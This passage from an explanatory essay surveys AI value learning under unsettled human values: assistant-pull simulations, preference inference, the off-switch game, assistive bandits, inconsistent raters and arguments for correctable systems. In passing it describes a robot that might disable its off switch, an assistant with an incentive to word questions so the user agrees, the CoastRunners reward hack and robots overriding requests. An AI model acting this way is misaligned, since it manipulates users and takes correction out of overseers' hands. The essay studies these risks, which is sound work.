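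That is good evidence that people will accept such a procedure, but not that the moves they approved were improvements. Elsa might sincerely say that jazz supplied what her old life had left out. Edelman and colleagues themselves list it as an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. A fuller record would still give Ana and her friends something to examine. If Ana says she now values leadership because it lets her train people well, her sister can ask how much training Ana has done this year.

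### Protecting people from change

Ammann thinks systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, so an assistant that avoided manipulation by never nudging anyone towards anything new would also be a failure. If Daniel's music service had stopped playing jazz because he slept through it, the music would have suited his taste but made it harder for him to outgrow that taste.

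Tomašev and colleagues simulated this kind of harm in a population of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. They used lists of numbers to represent each user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would serve the user best as conditions changed. Users learned from their surroundings and from one another, but each assistant built its picture from its user's past and pulled the user back towards that picture. The stronger the pull, the worse users did as conditions changed, and the longer they took to recover from a sudden shock.

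The researchers also solved a simpler version with one user and steady change. In that version, the user's values trail behind the ones that would suit her by

(*a* + *b*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) steps,

where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *b* is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and *c* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. With *b* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no pull on her. She is 40 steps behind if *a* is 0.1, and 100 if it is 0.4. Raising *b* to 0.4 as well would bring her back to 40. She is unlikely to notice any of this. In the model, she trusts the assistant as long as its picture matches her, and the size of the mismatch doesn't depend on how hard it is pulling. The two of them can fall behind together and get on very well.

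This doesn't show that real assistants hold people back. The simulation defines welfare as having values that fit current conditions, so anything that slows people's adjustment is bound to lower it. By this measure, someone who stayed decent while her country turned to persecution would count as badly adapted. The researchers say that resisting social change can be a moral necessity and that they are not making ethical claims. The model does show that an assistant can hold someone back without pushing any values of its own, just by relying on an outdated picture of her.

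They suggest that the assistant should loosen its pull and update its picture faster whenever the user's values no longer suit her circumstances. This works in the simulation because the program has information about which values would suit her, which Ana's assistant would lack. It might detect that she had stopped asking about choir rehearsals and started asking about the partners' accounts, but would have to work out from this whether to remind her of the choir or help her with the accounts.

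## Machines that learn values from people unsure of them

Using a change in Ana's questions to work out what she wants is an example of *value learning*, which means building an AI system that infers what people value and acts on its estimate. Researchers turned to it because people can rarely write down their values for a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that played the racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it had learned to get a high score by crashing round in circles. Its designers had failed to specify exactly what they wanted from a racing game, and specifying what someone wants from a career is likely to be harder.

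### From choices to preferences

A value-learning system takes a record of what someone did or said and an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and infers the preferences that best explain the record. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the record consists of behaviour, such as the evenings on which Ana stayed at the office. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare or rate responses. A second program learns to predict these judgements, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the program scores highly.

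Most systems assume that people usually choose what they prefer and, as in the kidney study, are less reliable when two options are close. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power β*u*. Here *u* is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows she hardly ever makes a mistake. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

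1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more she values the first.

Suppose Ana worked late on 88 of the last 100 evenings. The gap that best fits this record is about 2 if the system sets β at 1, and about 1 if it sets β at 2. The system can't tell a strong preference with many slips from a mild one with few, but either way it infers that she prefers working late.

That conclusion is wrong if she has a hidden love of free evenings and stays only because she dreads her boss's disapproval. But there is still a right conclusion, and the system might reach it with a better assumption about how fear affects her.

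Unsettled values cause a different problem. Suppose Ana tells her assistant on five days that she will accept the partnership and on five others that she will refuse. The formula gives a gap of zero, as if she were indifferent, when she is actually undecided. A signing bonus of $100 would then lead the assistant to accept on her behalf. A thousand more answers, split evenly, wouldn't correct the error because they would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

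### Separating wants from mistakes

With enough data, one might hope, a system could find out which of Ana's choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that data alone can't do this. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which gives a number to everything she might do in each situation, and a *planner*, which covers all the good and bad reasoning that turns her wants into behaviour. They then suppose that the system already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Several descriptions of Ana still fit:

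| What Ana wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Success at work and some free evenings | Fairly sensibly, with a weakness for praise |
| The exact opposite | By reliably choosing what is worst for her |
| Nothing at all | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| To do precisely what she does | Perfectly |

All four predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that acted on the second would ruin her life.

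The last three are obviously silly. Scientists often rule out silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann check whether that would work here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both Ana's wants and her way of pursuing them takes only a few extra symbols, so the second description is about as simple as the first. The third and fourth are close to the simplest possible, because they need little beyond a record of what she does. A sensible description has to be longer, because it must state the strength of every bias and explain why, for example, an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the silly descriptions, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations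 briefly, but they argue only informally that sensible ones are longer.

People guess one another's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not get these from watching behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose designing systems to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. Such a system would give more weight to decisions Ana had thought about for longer, and would rule out the possibility that she always does what is worst for her. It might still be unable to determine whether she left the contract at the office because she was busy or because she wanted to refuse.

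The system can't settle this by asking Ana either, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's assessments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. To conclude that Ana has a hidden value, the system has to treat some of her behaviour as a mistake by her own standards, and that requires an assumption it can't learn from her behaviour.

### The off-switch game

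Since a value-learning system will sometimes be wrong, people need to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have reason to let them. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

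Suppose Ana's assistant could accept the partnership for her. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to accepting being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Asks someone who knows what she wants | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
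| Asks someone who is right with probability *q* | 0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) | 10*q* − 4 |

A robot gains more from asking a person about a planned action when she knows what she wants, because she will then allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking someone who always decides correctly, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

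If Ana can make mistakes, asking beats acting only when 10*q* − 4 is more than 2, so *q*, her chance of being right, has to exceed 0.6. The assistant's own chance of being right if it accepts is also 0.6, so in this example it should ask only if Ana is more likely to be right than it is. If it were 95% confident that accepting was good for her, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

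In their fuller model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a robot has more reason to wait the less sure it is of what they want. Designers can't make it as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people with limited rationality and proves that the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

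The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

### When there is no right answer yet

Defining *q* as the probability that Ana gives the right answer assumes that there is one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow that a person may be unable to write her preferences down, but in their model the action still has a definite value for her. The model therefore suits cases where Ana's value is hidden from her. Her *q* might be low this week and higher after she has lived with each answer for a few days, as Lawlor recommends, so the assistant would have a good reason to wait.

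If Ana's values are unsettled, accepting is not yet worth either +10 or −10 to her, and an assistant that ignores this can make a serious mistake. Suppose she says yes on Monday and no on Thursday. If accepting has a fixed value for her, one of those answers was wrong, so the assistant might reasonably put *q* at 0.5. Asking her again is then worth 1 and accepting at once is worth 2, so her indecision becomes a reason for the assistant to decide for her.

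Designers could stipulate that whatever Ana answers becomes the right answer, which makes *q* equal to 1. The assistant now has a reason to ask, but it also has a reason to influence her. If saying yes makes the partnership worth 10 to her, then asking is worth 10 times the probability that she says yes, which is 6 if that probability is 60%. If the assistant could word the question so that she was sure to agree, asking would be worth 10. The same incentive led a system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

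It seems the assistant should ask Ana even when she knows no more than it does, because it is her life and settling the matter is partly up to her. Her sister would ask for the same reason before accepting a job in Ana's name, even if she thought Ana had no idea what she wanted. If Chang is right, nobody else can make the commitment for her. This reason to ask is just as strong when Ana is undecided. It isn't part of the game, though, so designers would have to add it, perhaps as a rule about which decisions an assistant may never make alone. Such a rule would sometimes stop the assistant from acting on a value of Ana's that it has identified and she hasn't.

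### Helping someone who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a robot could help someone who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In their version, the person requests a machine, but the robot intercepts the request and may play a different one. She sees the payout, which represents how much she enjoyed the result, while the robot sees only her requests.

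If a person knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong option, the robot can choose whichever option she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total reward lost to the robot's mistakes then stays below a fixed limit, however long they continue. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning what she likes. Suppose Ana tries job B on a bad day and asks for her familiar job A from then on. The robot keeps giving her A, so she never learns that B would suit her, and each request looks like more evidence that she prefers A. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two options, the person and the robot can get stuck this way permanently.

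A robot that takes into account that a person is still learning what she likes can avoid the trap, as long as she asks most often for whatever has gone best so far. The robot usually gives her what she has requested most often. Occasionally it gives her something she didn't ask for, but it does so less and less as time passes. In the long run, she almost always gets what suits her best.

The researchers also simulated people with different ways of learning, each playing four machines for 50 rounds, with every play paying 1 or 0. One simulated person stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss. This is a poor strategy on its own because she abandons good machines after a single loss. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last play paid. With its help, she averaged 3.5 points less than the best machine would have paid, while the best strategy without help fell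 3.2 points short. When the robot wrongly assumed that she already knew her tastes, she did about 2 points worse than with no help. The same assumption harmed four of the five kinds of learner.

People may therefore be easier to help if they react openly. Ana's assistant might learn more from "that was a dreadful meeting" than from a month of careful choices. Chan and colleagues tested no real people in their experiments and say research on how people actually learn is needed.

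Their model covers only tastes that people already have but haven't discovered, since each machine's chance of paying out is fixed from the start. If trying something could change what Ana likes, a robot that chose her samples would also influence which tastes she acquired. The simulated people also never minded when the robot overrode their requests, but Ana surely would.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

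Developers who train chatbots on human ratings assume that the raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in two widely used collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello", an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

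The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 inconsistent answers were *non-attitudes*, or answers with no preference behind them, and that in another 14 the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. One rater in the second group gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, so they don't imply that most ratings are non-attitudes.

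In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When the researchers judged two requests to mean the same thing, a rater's scores for them were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

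Such inconsistency matters because it may not average out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters saw more harm, and that leaving out the least consistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and seeing harm could partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce better chatbots.

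Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases. If they are right, designers can discard the scores for "Hello" without losing information. The scores for the reply about Kanye contain some information about what the rater was weighing, but a system shouldn't treat either score as her settled view. Raters may also differ on whether "helpful" means informative or comforting. Each rater could still answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference, and designers would have to ask a clearer question.

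### Talking before choosing

If people construct some of their preferences when asked, the questioning could give them more help. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that first holds a conversation with each person. In their main study, 21 people watched a computer character gather apples among orchards belonging to different characters, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. Each person explained their judgments on a few examples. A language model guessed which features they were using, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their reaction. It then asked about a case it was unsure of. Finally, the participants labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the model could predict those labels.

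The system that used a reflective conversation was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system that collected explanations without one. Guessing would get 50%, because the scoring gave respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the two systems were right 65% and 53% of the time. An ordinary neural network that learned from 30 of a person's own labels did worse than the conversational system on respect, at 59%, but better on the car, at 79%.

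The participants differed about what respect is. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. Some said their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, partly because of the system's suggestions.

This makes the improvement harder to interpret. The conversation may have helped people put into words a view they already held. But because they labelled the scenarios afterwards, it may also have shifted their views towards features the system had mentioned, making their labels easier for it to predict. Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting a preference always affects how it forms. A further experiment could give similar people different suggestions. If their definitions of respect then differed widely, that would be evidence that the conversation had helped to create them.

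An assistant could help Ana in the same way, by asking whether she had thought about training junior staff. She might be glad of the question, but she would still have reason to ask why it had mentioned training and not her choir.

### Preferences as evidence rather than the target

The methods so far all try to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences. They call a view *preferentist* if it holds that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that a well-designed AI system should satisfy them too. IEAI (2026), a research brief on value alignment, has since adopted the term.

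Their main complaint, which Edelman and colleagues share, is that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. If Ana's assistant has only a record that she prefers small clients to large ones, it can't predict how she would feel about a large client who wanted careful work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option by each of the things she cares about, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. An assistant using this model could record that the partnership is better for Ana's standing and worse for her evenings without inventing a rate of exchange between the two. As an example of a choice that weighing may not settle, they describe deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

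They don't object to learning preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also accept that an assistant might sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. But that doesn't help when her values really change, since neither the old values nor the new ones have to be the better informed ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do, by standards that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and stays neutral about which is best. It leaves her values room to grow without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her hurt other people. They point out that developers already do something like this when they ask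 raters whether a response is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and the goal is to meet that standard rather than to satisfy the raters.

This fits Ana's case better than the off-switch calculation does, because it gives her assistant a reason to leave the decision to her even when she has no settled preference for it to discover.

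A defender of preferences can reply that a standard for good assistants is only a preference about assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that preferences can be evidence for a standard without being the standard, just as doctors' opinions are evidence of what good treatment is but don't define it. The defender might also say that richer mathematics can represent gaps in a person's ranking, for instance by giving each option several scores instead of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such tools themselves, so this part of the dispute is largely about how broadly to define "preference".

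A more serious difficulty is that people may have no settled view of what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include harmlessness in their list of standards, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave different answers to the same question about it. Agreement among the people affected would help only if they had thought the matter through. An assistant that lets values grow without manipulating them must also be able to tell growth from damage, and every test for that had exceptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list of standards and that society will have to decide on one.

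### Two arguments for correctable machines

If nobody can be sure that a system has learned the right values, people have reason to want it *correctable*, meaning that they can stop or change it without it resisting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI safety, argues that human wanting is provisional, so a system meant to serve it has to be correctable. An assistant that had recorded Ana's wants perfectly when she was 25, and followed them ever since, would now be pushing her towards a partnership she has cooled on, and she could stop it only if it were correctable.

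An assistant that tried to keep up with Ana by itself, by aiming at whatever she comes to want, would face the same difficulty of telling whether a change in her values was growth or damage. If her values are unsettled, it may also have nothing to aim at until she has made up her mind.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, setting out how it should behave and why. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude generally to put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

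The off-switch game helps show why a general priority on deferring to people might be safer than letting a model work out each time whether to defer. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to an action being good, and a person would judge the action correctly 90% of the time. If a good action is worth +10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0, the model calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. But if its values are flawed, its probability estimate may be wrong too. If the real probability is only 60%, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5. Always deferring would therefore lower the expected value by 0.5 when the model's estimate is right and raise it by 3 when the real probability is 60%. With these figures, deferring is better on average if the chance of such overconfidence is more than one in seven.

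Anthropic's argument gets weaker as people get better at checking a model's values, whereas Benson-Tilsen's would apply even to a machine that had learned someone's present values perfectly. The arguments also have different implications for who should be able to make corrections. Ana is the natural person to correct her assistant if the problem is that her wants are provisional. But if the problem is that the model may be flawed, its developer also has a claim to correct it, and the developer may not want what Ana wants.

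Being correctable doesn't ensure that anyone will make the right corrections. If the assistant had spent a year making partnership look attractive to Ana, she could be free to correct it at any time but see no reason to.
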